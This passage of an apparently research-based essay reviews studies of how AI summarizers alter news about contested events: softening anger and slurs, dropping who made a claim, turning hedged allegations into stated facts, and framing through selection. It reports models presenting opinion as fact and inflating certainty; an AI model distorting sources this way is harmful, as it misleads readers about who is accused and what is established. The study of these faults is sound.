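Xia and colleagues examined 20 articles and their 60 summaries to find the reason. Praise often consisted of upbeat framing and one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a summary. Criticism tended to consist of substantive charges against a politician or policy, which a summary has to include because they are the article's subject. Criticism of Republicans also tended to fill the whole article, while criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans. 27% of the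 anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of the anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

This is a plausible account of why criticism of Republicans survived. It explains less well why praise of Republicans faded more often than praise of Democrats, a difference that was significant only in Edge. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of those of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may really be biased here, and the evidence seems to support them.

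None of these figures measures the intent attributed to the actors. An article can oppose a party on grounds of incompetence, and a summary can keep that opposition without suggesting that anyone meant harm.

### When the event was violent

Toning down a report can improve it. Xia and colleagues cite earlier research in which partisan news increased polarization and hostility toward the other party, and negative coverage lowered people's well-being and drove many of them away from news altogether. A reader who wants to know what happened at a protest does not need the reporter's indignation. When the two sides dispute who started the violence, that indignation may also lead readers to take a side before the facts are known.

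The opposing argument is that some events ought to sound terrible. If soldiers have killed civilians, an even tone can make the killing seem routine. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026), a test of how models behave in conflict settings, lists "false balance" among the harmful patterns it tests for, meaning the presentation of two sides as equal when international law, a tribunal or overwhelming evidence has established who is responsible. A summary can be calm without doing this, but an attempt to sound neutral could easily lead to it.

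When GPT-5.2 rated ideology for the audit, it had to ignore views that the writer merely quoted, but its instructions for rating anger had no such rule. A restrained article that quotes a furious mother could therefore count as angry, and a summary that left her out would count as toned down. But her fury is a fact about the event, and omitting it does not make the reporting more neutral.

Kaur and Arora take a position between these two. They want war coverage to help de-escalate conflict, but also to show people's emotional turmoil and humanize every side. On this view, a summary should remove the hostility in the coverage but keep the grief, and a single negativity score would not distinguish between losing one and losing the other.

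Suppose an article says "Soldiers massacred 40 villagers in their beds." Two summaries are calmer:

- "Soldiers killed 40 villagers in their beds."
- "Forty villagers died in a night-time military operation."

The first drops a word that condemns the soldiers but keeps the facts on which a reader might condemn them. If the army says the villagers were fighters, "killed" is also the safer word. The second hides who did the killing and makes the deaths sound like a by-product of something else. An anger score would fall in both cases. Negative articles about crime, guns, the Middle East and the war in Ukraine were significantly more likely to get neutral summaries than those in the audit's baseline category, so the difference between these two kinds of softening matters most on topics where violence is common. Judging whether softening is a fault requires checking whether the summary kept the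 facts that explained the article's tone, which the audit did not record.

### Softening when the length stays the same

Paraphrasing avoids most of the length problem, because a paraphrase doesn't have to leave anything out. For *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues collected 23,347 sentences from the web that contained slang, slurs or obscenities. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each sentence three times, with no instructions about style. It refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests.

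Ten linguists, all native English speakers, then sorted a sample into four levels: formal or polite, informal, derogatory and taboo. They did not know which sentences were paraphrases. In the 2,269 sentences they labelled, politeness survived far better than abuse:

| Level of the original | Paraphrases that kept the level | Average change, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
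| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

Some of this pattern is built into the scale, because a taboo sentence can only move down and a polite one only up. But if the labels were just noisy, about as many sentences should have moved up between any two levels as down, and a statistical test firmly rejected that symmetry.

The study suggests how softer wording could remove evidence of intent. One paraphrase replaced a homophobic slur with "individual". If an attacker shouted that slur during an assault, it may be the best evidence that hatred was the motive, and a report that the attacker "called out to the individual" would make the attack seem random. The sentences in the study were not reports of events, however, so it does not measure how paraphrasing changes news.

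Other work also finds that language models soften emotion. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when several models continued or answered posts from Reddit and Twitter, they replaced much of the anger, fear and sadness with a neutral or even cheerful tone. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that training models on human preferences reduces sentiment in their summaries by roughly 25% to 40%, depending on the method.

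Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a language model. Among those who let the model write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without a model. The researchers randomized access, but participants chose how heavily to use the model. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write, so the model may not have caused the whole difference.

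A second experiment avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise them. They then counted words that a standard dictionary links to emotions. The students' own revisions changed most categories by less than 5%. The models increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%.

Model-written text can take a more neutral position while using more emotional words. Part of the increase may come from denser prose, since the models also used more adjectives and far fewer pronouns, and a dictionary count of emotional words rises when a text has fewer grammatical words. Either way, emotional vocabulary is a poor guide to stance. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked only to correct the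 grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

### Asking readers what an actor meant

Psychologists ask people about the intent they ascribe to others. One common instrument, the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, contains 15 short stories in which something unpleasant happens to the reader (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025, *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*). In five stories the other person clearly acts on purpose, in five it is an accident, and in five the intent is unclear. In one story, the reader walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh.

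After each story, people rate how deliberate the act was on a six-point scale, and they rate their anger and how much they blame the person on five-point scales. They also explain in their own words why the person acted that way and what they themselves would do. Trained raters score the explanations for hostility, so "they were laughing at me" would score higher than "someone told a joke".

The separate questions are useful because the answers can differ. In a group of people with brain injuries, hostile explanations correlated at 0.64 with ratings of intent and at 0.50 with blame. The correlation with anger was only 0.23 and was not statistically significant. In a sample of students, the three correlations were more similar, at 0.49, 0.38 and 0.41. Anger and perceived hostility are therefore related, but neither can replace the other as a measure.

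Scoring the explanations by hand is slow, so Lyu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to do it, using the answers of 84 people, and tested it on those of 86 others. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.93, slightly above the 0.88 between the two human raters. The correlation was lower on the student sample, which had different raters, but still above 0.75. These figures compare each person's average over many stories, and averaging cancels some of the errors on single answers. A researcher who wanted to score reactions to one summary would need to check the model on single answers first.

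Turning the questionnaire into a test of summaries would require changing what varies. The questionnaire gives everyone the same stories, so differences in the answers reflect the people. If a researcher assigned people at random to read either an article or its summary, the difference between the groups would reflect the text:

shift in ascribed intent = average rating after the summary − average rating after the article.

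In an invented example, readers of an article about the rubber bullets rate the officers' intent at 3.2 out of 6, and readers of its summary rate it at 4.1. The summary has made the act seem more deliberate by 0.9 points, even if both texts are equally calm. Asking readers "Why did the officers fire?" would show whether the summary had shifted their explanations from "they panicked" to "they wanted to punish the crowd". Some groups see hostility more readily than others, so the article and the summary need readers from a similar mix of groups. No large study of model summaries appears to have used such a test.

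### How models get from intent to blame

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, studied how models judge people in a story once they know what those people intended. They separate responsibility, or being accountable for an event, from blame, or deserving moral criticism. Someone with a good excuse can be responsible without deserving blame. They describe each person on five dimensions:

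- intention: whether the person performed the action deliberately
- voluntariness: whether the person acted free of coercion, authority or pressure
- foreknowledge: whether the person knew, or should have foreseen, what would happen
- controllability: whether the person could have prevented it
- obligation: whether the person had a duty to prevent it

Intention here refers to the action, not its result. An officer who fires on purpose acts with intention even if they only wanted to scare the crowd. News reports often leave it unclear whether an injury was also intended, and a summary can easily present it as deliberate even if only the shot was known to be.

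In one of their stories, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader and the soldier who carries out the order both know, and the platoon leader chooses that building anyway. A summary could read "Workers were injured when an artillery strike ordered by a general hit the building they were cleaning." Every word is true and the tone is calm, but the summary omits the platoon leader and the general's ignorance, so most readers would probably blame the general.

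Yu and colleagues asked 32 models 7,639 questions about such stories. The models had to rate responsibility or blame as high, medium, low or none. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as the human experts 58% of the time. The two experts had agreed with each other on 86.8% of judgments, and the benchmark kept only the questions on which they agreed. The models did worse than people, even on cases that people found relatively clear.

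To see what lay behind the answers, Yu and colleagues examined five small open models with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact, such as whether an act was intentional, from the numbers inside a model just before it answers. If *z* is the list of those numbers, the probe estimates

probability that the act was intentional = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*),

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from labelled stories and σ turns any number into a probability. Guessing would be right half the time. In the three larger models the probes approached 90% for intention and obligation, and they did less well on foreknowledge.

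A model can contain information without using it, so the next step was to change the numbers. The researchers took a direction *v* from the probe's weights, after removing most of its overlap with the other dimensions, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state *h*:

new state = *h* + α*v* to strengthen the dimension, or *h* − α*v* to weaken it.

If a model uses a dimension such as intention as people do, strengthening it should increase the responsibility or blame the model assigns, and weakening it should reduce them. Changes to intention and obligation had these effects in all five models, for both kinds of judgment, when made 60% or 80% of the way through the model's layers. The effects were larger than those of a random direction and of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Controllability had the fewest reliable effects.

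This evidence is indirect for summaries, because none of the models had to write one. A model can copy "the general did not know" into a summary without judging the general. The study is more directly relevant to models that evaluate summaries, because they would have to make these same judgments. The five dimensions are also a sensible checklist for comparing a summary with its source, since theories of blame predict that omitting information about any of them can change whom readers condemn.

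Readers also infer intent from outcomes. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) recounts an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which a company chairman approves a plan for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment. 82% of participants said the chairman had caused the side effect intentionally when it was harmful, but only 23% said so when it was helpful. A summary that reports a harm but omits the actor's main goal may make readers even more likely to judge the harm intentional. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found the same asymmetry in fine-tuned models, but little of it in the same models before fine-tuning.

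Models seem more charitable than people, however, when they judge motives. In Wu and Shi (2026), *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, models judging a whistleblower who had reported a colleague gave more weight than people did to duty and concern for others, and less to self-interest and a wish to do harm. Probes suggested that this happened because the signal for bad motives was already weak inside the model and because the model rated good motives higher than its internal signal warranted.

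In free text the model rarely suggested that the whistleblower was hostile toward the colleague, but it did so readily once the story gave a reason for hostility. If summarizers behave the same way, they will repeat a hostile motive that an article explains and leave out one that it only hints at. A simple test would be to compare summaries of paired articles that differ only in whether they explain the motive.

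## How certain the event seems

An account can name the right actor and the right motive and still be too sure of both. Take an invented news item:

> Two former guards told investigators that the mayor may have ordered the shooting. Prosecutors allege that he then destroyed the radio logs. He denies both accusations.

Expressed certainty is how firmly a text states a claim, whether or not the claim is true. In a news report, it depends mostly on hedges, reporting verbs and the sources given for each claim. Hedges, such as "may", "possibly" and "appears to", leave room for doubt. Among reporting verbs, "alleged" leaves the truth of a claim open, "said" is close to neutral, and "confirmed" or "revealed" presents the claim as true. The sources given here are two former guards and the prosecutors.

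A summary can make the accusations firmer by changing any of these:

| Change | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the hedge | Two former guards told investigators that the mayor ordered the shooting. | The guards now sound sure |
| Drop the claim sourcing | The mayor may have ordered the shooting. | Two people's suspicion becomes the newspaper's own |
| Replace the verb | Prosecutors confirmed that he destroyed the radio logs. | An accusation becomes a finding |
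| Drop all three | The mayor ordered the shooting and destroyed the radio logs. | Both accusations become facts |

Most of these edits shorten the text, so a model told to be brief may well make them. They are easy to overlook because none adds a person or an event. Deleting "He denies both accusations" leaves the other sentences unchanged, but readers no longer learn that anyone disputes the accusations.

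A summary can also make an event seem less certain. If a court had convicted the mayor, "the mayor allegedly ordered the shooting" would benefit him by making an established fact sound like a rumour. Sentence checking tends to miss such understatement, so a measure of certainty has to detect both increases and decreases.

### Comparing two texts

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, built such a measure and applied it to models that rewrite scientific and medical text. In one case, a radiologist reporting on a chest X-ray noted extra space behind the breastbone and gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the radiologist's sentence and attributed the space to the disease.

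Suppose that *c* is a number from 0 to 1 for how certain a text sounds. Then

certainty difference = *c*(model's version) − *c*(source).

The difference is positive when the model made the claim firmer and negative when it made the claim weaker. Certainty distortion is the share of texts for which the difference is not zero. It is the sum of upward distortion (the share in which certainty rose) and downward distortion (the share in which it fell). If certainty rises in 30 of 100 pairs of texts, falls in 20 and stays the same in 50, the distortion is 30% + 20% = 50%, and the ratio of rises to falls is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. Because the measure counts changed texts, a change from "might" to "may" counts as much as one from "might" to "certainly did".

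In practice, nobody can measure *c* directly from a text. Belem and colleagues first tried programs that score each text by itself, but their scores barely rose further once a sentence sounded fairly sure. One program gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. They therefore used a model judge, a language model that scores texts in place of human annotators, to compare the two texts directly.

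The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, receives the source and the rewrite as Text A and Text B, without being told which is which. It writes out what makes each text sound certain or uncertain, then picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. Models can favour a text because of its position, so the judge repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker answer counts. If they favour opposite texts, the pair counts as a tie. The two answers conflicted for 7% to 13% of paraphrased scientific findings, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases.

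To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 American adults with university degrees compare 20 pairs each, from a pool of 240. The participants agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). The researchers then compared each person's answers with the average answer of everyone else, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The typical person scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47. The judge is therefore a better guide to what readers in general perceive than one randomly chosen reader, though 0.47 is still a moderate correlation.

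A separate test shows how often the judge may report a change in certainty that isn't there. Models edited scientific findings to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain. An early version of the judge recognized 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. For 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported a rise in certainty in nine and a fall in four, and gave inconsistent answers for another 25. People also had trouble agreeing on these pairs, so some of the 13 reported differences may be real. But a distortion rate of about 10% could be mostly noise, and higher rates probably include some noise too.

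### Firmer more often than weaker

Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase 397 findings from research papers or rewrite them as a *New York Times* journalist would. The models also paraphrased or simplified 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. The first four columns of figures show the share of rewrites that changed the certainty. The last two show how many rewrites raised the certainty for every one that lowered it.

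| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
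| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, but Llama did the reverse with X-ray findings. Llama and GPT-5.4 nano strengthened and weakened scientific findings about equally often.

All five models changed certainty more often in news style than in a plain paraphrase. Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered" where the original had only "provide evidence". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' own verbs, which probably explains its lower rate. In one original text, three in four participants "perceived" some alcohol advertisements to breach the advertising code. In Claude's paraphrase, they "identified" the advertisements as violating it, which presents their opinion as fact. In a summary of a contested event, the same change could turn "witnesses believed the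 man was armed" into "witnesses saw that the man was armed".

Most of the changes were slight. Counting only the answers "clearly" more or less certain lowers distortion in news style from 44–75% to 4–16%. Even then, four of the five models made findings clearly more certain 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as clearly less certain. An older scoring program, which rates each text separately, also found fewer changes than the judge (29% to 42% in news style), but it found more rises than falls in certainty for all five models. The tendency to raise certainty therefore looks better established than the size of the distortion.

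Journalists also change how certain findings seem. When the judge compared findings of the same kind with journalists' versions of them, it found a change in 23.9%. That is well below the models' rates, but the journalists were writing real articles and may have had other information and aims. A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentence and instructions.

Part of the imbalance could arise because a hedged claim can gain more certainty than it can lose. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the scientific findings by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the least certain findings firmer, but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that already sounded very certain.

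### Larger models, longer texts and repeated rewriting

Larger models did somewhat better within two of the three families tested. In news style, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7. In the Gemini family it fell from 75.3% to 69.5%. The largest GPT model, GPT-5.4, distorted 46.1% of findings, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano, but its errors were different. It made 15.1% of the findings firmer, so it must have weakened about 31%. A newsroom that switched models could therefore end up understating findings instead of overstating them, with no gain in accuracy. For paraphrases of X-ray findings, size made no consistent difference.

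Belem and colleagues also tested texts longer than a single sentence, which is closer to summarizing a whole news article. They had the models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts, summarize each abstract in one sentence, and rewrite 800 complete X-ray findings sections. The judge then found the claims that appeared in both the original and the new text and compared their certainty. In the abstracts, 15% to 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. In the X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of the matched claims changed.

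The results for abstracts are the study's closest evidence on news summaries, but also its least certain. Nobody has checked this version of the judge against a panel of readers, and the figures pool paraphrases with summaries. The matching step also leaves out any claim that the model dropped, so if a summary of the item about the mayor kept both accusations word for word and omitted his denial, this measure would show no change.

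Information about current events is often rewritten several times, for instance as it passes from a news agency to a newspaper to a chatbot. To imitate this, the researchers had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, for up to five rounds. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. For X-ray findings, the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original kept growing, from 20% after one round to 40% after five for Claude Haiku, while the share that sounded less certain stayed roughly level. In one chain, the description of tiny pockets of fluid changed from saying they "could be" there to saying they "may be present" and finally that they "are present".

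The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges and similar markers per 100 words as the scientific ones, so there were more to drop. This difference is consistent with the pattern but doesn't prove what caused it. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) discusses a similar problem, which it calls memory compression, in assistants that condense their own notes.

### What an instruction to preserve certainty achieved

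The obvious remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original's certainty. Belem and colleagues cumulatively added three instructions to their prompts for scientific findings: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, average distortion across the five models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style.

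The instructions about meaning and hallucination reduced rises and falls in certainty about equally, so certainty still rose more often than it fell. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of this imbalance, bringing the ratio of rises to falls close to 1 or below. With all three instructions, certainty rose in 19.4% of paraphrases and fell in about 21%.

A ratio of 1 describes the whole collection of texts, so individual summaries can still be wrong. If a model summarizes 100 claims about a riot, strengthening 20 and weakening 20, its summaries are on average as certain as the sources. Yet one of them may state as fact that the mayor ordered the shooting, while another describes a beating that everyone saw on video as an "alleged" assault. These errors cancel out in the average, but a reader who sees only one summary gets the full effect of its error.

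Even when the ratio of strengthened to weakened claims is 1, the summaries can be biased. If most of the 20 strengthened claims accuse the protesters and most of the 20 weakened ones accuse the police, readers of the collection will come away with a worse view of the protesters than the sources support. An audit of summaries of contested events should therefore report how many claims changed, and count the strengthened and weakened accusations against each party separately.

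Some of the remaining 40% is probably noise from the judge, given how it treated pairs that were meant to match, but it would take a lot of noise to explain all of it. Belem and colleagues conclude that a plain instruction rebalances the errors more than it prevents them, and they suggest comparing each rewrite with its source before accepting it.

### Why claims become firmer

Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound firmer, possibly because hedges take up space and a sentence still works without them. But news style still had a significant effect after the researchers controlled for length and similarity of meaning. Even when news-style rewrites were within one word of the source's length, several models made about half of them firmer than the source. Telling a model to write longer summaries would probably help a little.

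Chance is a less likely cause. A chatbot normally picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so it might sometimes produce a firmer phrase. But when the researchers made the models take the most probable word each time, distortion went up by 9% to 20%, mostly because the summaries raised certainty more often. The firmer wording seems to be what these models are most likely to write.

Models might also make claims sound more certain when they already accept them. Belem and colleagues asked the models how far they accepted each scientific finding and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to explain much. This is mildly reassuring for political news, since it gives no sign that models state as fact whatever they agree with. But few of the findings would divide people as a disputed killing does, so the result may not hold for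 such events.

Two further explanations remain untested. Models may have learned the habits of different kinds of writing. Science journalism often drops hedges, while radiologists have settled phrases for degrees of doubt, which would fit the higher rates for science. This cannot fully explain the changes, because the models also changed certainty when asked only to paraphrase. The changes may also come from the training that turns a word predictor into a chatbot. Earlier research on question answering found that models came to prefer confident phrases after training on human preferences, and that the preference data penalized expressions of doubt. The EBU also cites work in which OpenAI argues that tests reward models for guessing instead of admitting that they do not know. Neither finding settles whether training explains the changes, because answering a question from memory is a different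 task from rewriting a text that already contains the right hedge.

### Would news about contested events show the same pattern?

Belem and colleagues used only scientific and medical texts in English. Their "news" is a single research finding written in newspaper style, with no accuser or accused. They list legal texts among the areas still to be tested. No study appears to have scored changes in certainty for reports of contested events.

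The result would carry over only if models treat attributions much as they treat hedges. They might not, because dropping "police said" from a report on a protest can make one party's account read as established fact, while dropping "we find" from a research paper usually loses little, since "we" usually means the paper's authors. Developers may also have trained models to be careful with accusations of crime, in which case summaries could state fewer claims as fact and call more proven acts "alleged".

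The judge would also need new validation. Its instructions are to pick the text that presents its main finding more confidently. In "Police said protesters threw bottles", the main finding could be that protesters threw bottles or that police said they did. If the judge chose the second, it might miss that a summary without "Police said" makes the bottle-throwing seem more certain.

It is also unclear which of the rates in the table to expect. The highest rates came from changing a text's style, so they are probably a poor guide to summaries of news articles, which are already in news style. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may alter X-ray findings less than scientific findings because an X-ray finding describes one patient who is not in the training data, whereas a scientific finding may resemble something that is. A report on yesterday's shooting also describes something absent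 from the training data, which would suggest a lower rate. But such reports are also full of hedges and sourced claims, and certainty kept rising with each rewrite in texts of that kind.

Two studies of news offer some direct evidence, though neither measures certainty on a scale. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents on the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States, nearly all of them news articles or legal documents. They then asked the kind of questions a reporter might ask. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents did not support.

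The tools more often made these errors by adding unsupported interpretation or omitting who had made a claim than by inventing names or numbers, which accounted for few of them. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes the tools kept a hedge but omitted the source, using phrases such as "is seen as" without saying by whom. In one answer, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a motive that was not in the document it cited.

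NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, made errors in 2 of 15 answers, but they were the same kinds of errors. One person labelled all the answers, the study covers one topic, and Hagar and colleagues treat their figures more as a sign of what can go wrong than as error rates. Their evidence shows that models remove the sourcing from political claims, which could not be tested with the scientific data.

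The EBU audit found similar results in a much larger sample. Overall, 6% of answers significantly blurred opinion and fact, but the share ranged from 1% to 17% between broadcasters. When asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", words taken from an interview with a Czech politician. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with this kind of problem fell from 12% to 3% between the two audits.

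The 6% is not directly comparable with distortion rates of 40% and more, because the journalists counted only problems they considered significant, in answers that often contained little opinion. It is better compared, though only roughly, with the 4% to 16% of scientific findings that became clearly firmer or weaker.

Some of the errors in the audit go beyond omitting an attribution such as "police said". Gemini counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported what critics thought. A reader would take this for a judgment by a neutral news organization. Perplexity found nothing in the Georgian broadcaster's coverage about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. One BBC journalist complained that the summaries failed to give "we don't know" as an answer, although that is often the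 most accurate answer available early in a contested event.

### Checklists for certainty and claim sourcing

Evaluators can use a checklist to look for these faults one at a time. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 30 questions for comparing a summary with its source. About a third concern certainty, for example whether the summary leaves out hedges such as "may" or "suggests", presents speculation as fact, credits claims to the wrong people, or turns one person's claim into a broader consensus.

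A model scores every question from 1 to 10. The method averages the scores within five groups, including "Certainty Calibration". A small network trained on English examples then uses the five averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful. On summaries of BBC news articles in eight other languages, this method had a balanced accuracy of 74.9%, while asking the same model directly for a verdict gave 70.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

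The gain is useful, but it was measured for the list of questions as a whole. The test had human labels only for overall faithfulness, so it cannot show whether the questions about dropped hedges detect them. Some questions also overlap heavily, and two about claim sourcing are identical.

For contested events, the larger weakness is that nearly all the questions about certainty test for overstatement. The toolkit from the EBU and BBC has a similar slant, listing "over-confident tone" among its types of error. Few of these questions would catch a summary that described a convicted mayor's crime as an allegation. With a fuller checklist, a reviewer would record who makes each claim in the source, how firmly, and whether anyone denies it, then check the summary for the same details. For the item about the mayor, the reviewer would check that the summary keeps the guards' "may", attributes the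 accusation about the logs to the prosecutors, and applies his denial to both claims.

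## What is kept, what is left out and how the whole is framed

A summary can name every actor, keep every hedge and still favour one side through the facts it leaves out. Take an invented report and two summaries of it:

> On Monday, strikers blocked the gates of a steelworks and threw stones at a lorry, injuring the driver. On Tuesday, security guards beat a group of strikers, and nine went to hospital. One of them, Marta Oliva, a 34-year-old welder, lost an eye. The union called the beating "revenge". The company said its guards had feared for their lives.

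- the welder summary: "Guards at a steelworks beat striking workers, and Marta Oliva, a 34-year-old welder, lost an eye. The union called the beating 'revenge'."
- the lorry summary: "Strikers at a steelworks threw stones at a lorry, injuring the driver. The next day guards beat strikers, and nine went to hospital. The company said its guards had feared for their lives."

The report supports every statement in both. But in the welder summary the guards attack people who seem to have done nothing, while in the lorry summary they seem to be reacting to violence. The two differ in what they select and where they begin:

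| | Welder summary | Lorry summary |
|---|---|---|
| Strikers' acts kept | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Guards' acts kept | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Opening act | guards beat strikers | strikers throw stones |
| Side that gives its view | union | company |
| Injured people | one, with a name, age and job | ten, all unnamed |

Actor retention doesn't count acts that a summary drops, so both summaries would score 100%. The first two rows of the table account for dropped acts by giving the share of each party's acts in the source that the summary mentions. This share doesn't reflect order. If the lorry summary had put the beating first and the stones last, its shares would be the same, but the guards would look less like people responding to an attack. The point at which the source report begins matters too. If the company had sacked the union's leaders on Sunday, a report that began there would make the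 strikers look like they were also responding.

Selection of this kind was behind many of the negative summaries of neutral articles in the browser audit.

### Victims with names and victims in totals

People tend to feel more compassion for one identifiable victim than for many anonymous ones. AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass (2025), in *Media Coverage of War Victims*, cite an experiment in which a single sick child drew more distress and larger donations than a group of children with the same needs. They then looked at how more than 14,000 articles about the first year of the war in Gaza portrayed victims. A language model extracted each mention of Israeli or Palestinian civilians and recorded whether the mention told an individual's story or described a group.

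*The New York Times* had one individual story for every six group mentions of Israelis, and one for every twelve group mentions of Palestinians. The odds that a mention concerned an individual were lower for Palestinians than for Israelis by 41% at the *Times*, 29% at CNN and 15% at the BBC. Al Jazeera English showed no significant difference. Access may explain part of the gap, since Israel kept foreign reporters out of Gaza except on visits under military control, and reporters who cannot meet people have fewer personal stories to tell.

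The three Western outlets published roughly as many stories about Israeli casualties as about Palestinian ones, although there were about 20 Palestinian casualties for each Israeli one. Al Jazeera published about eight stories about Palestinian casualties for each one about Israeli casualties. AlShebli and colleagues regard equal space for such unequal losses as a bias, but they call the casualty ratio a crude baseline and accept that a sudden massacre at the start of a war will attract extra coverage. Whether a summary of such a war is balanced depends on whether balance means equal space or space in proportion to casualties, and anyone who tells a model to "cover both sides equally" has in effect chosen equal space.

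People wrote all these articles, so the study, like the earlier counts of assailants and victims in Gaza coverage, shows patterns that a summarizer may carry over from its sources. A short summary has little room for personal stories, and if it keeps just one, the choice of victim matters more than it did in the article.

### How often summaries frame an event

Pastorino and Moosavi's FIFO benchmark tries to count framing directly. It covers 15,499 summaries by 27 systems of articles from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries written by people. A summary counts as framed if it presents the article through an identifiable interpretive lens, for instance through selective emphasis, evaluative wording or an assignment of responsibility. For one article, the human summary reported a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat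 as burgers and sausages, while one system wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal".

Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) labelled every summary as framed or not framed, and the majority decided the label. A linguistics expert labelled 320 randomly chosen summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. Cohen's kappa between the majority labels and the expert labels was 0.616, which is reasonable for such a loose concept but leaves many errors.

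To correct for these errors, Pastorino and Moosavi used the 320 expert labels. The experts confirmed 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, and they judged 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had passed to be framed as well. If the jury marks 60% of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

0.6 × 0.778 + 0.4 × 0.163 ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

The correction pulls every system's rate towards the middle. Corrected rates must lie between 16.3% and 77.8%, and a 10-point gap between two systems in the jury's labels shrinks to about 6 points.

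Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama framed more often than smaller, older ones such as BART and FLAN-T5, and often more than the human writers. The smaller models' low rates may simply reflect summaries too garbled to convey any interpretation. Within model families, however, the larger versions framed slightly less (a correlation of −0.44), so training probably matters more than size. Models further trained on XSum had rates about 8 to 19 points lower than their base versions. That training teaches a model to imitate the BBC's one-sentence style, so it may not reduce framing in longer summaries or in summaries of other news.

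The human writers framed 31% of their summaries on health and science and about 53% of those on political news. Nearly all the more capable models framed political news more often than the human writers did, and many did the same for health and science.

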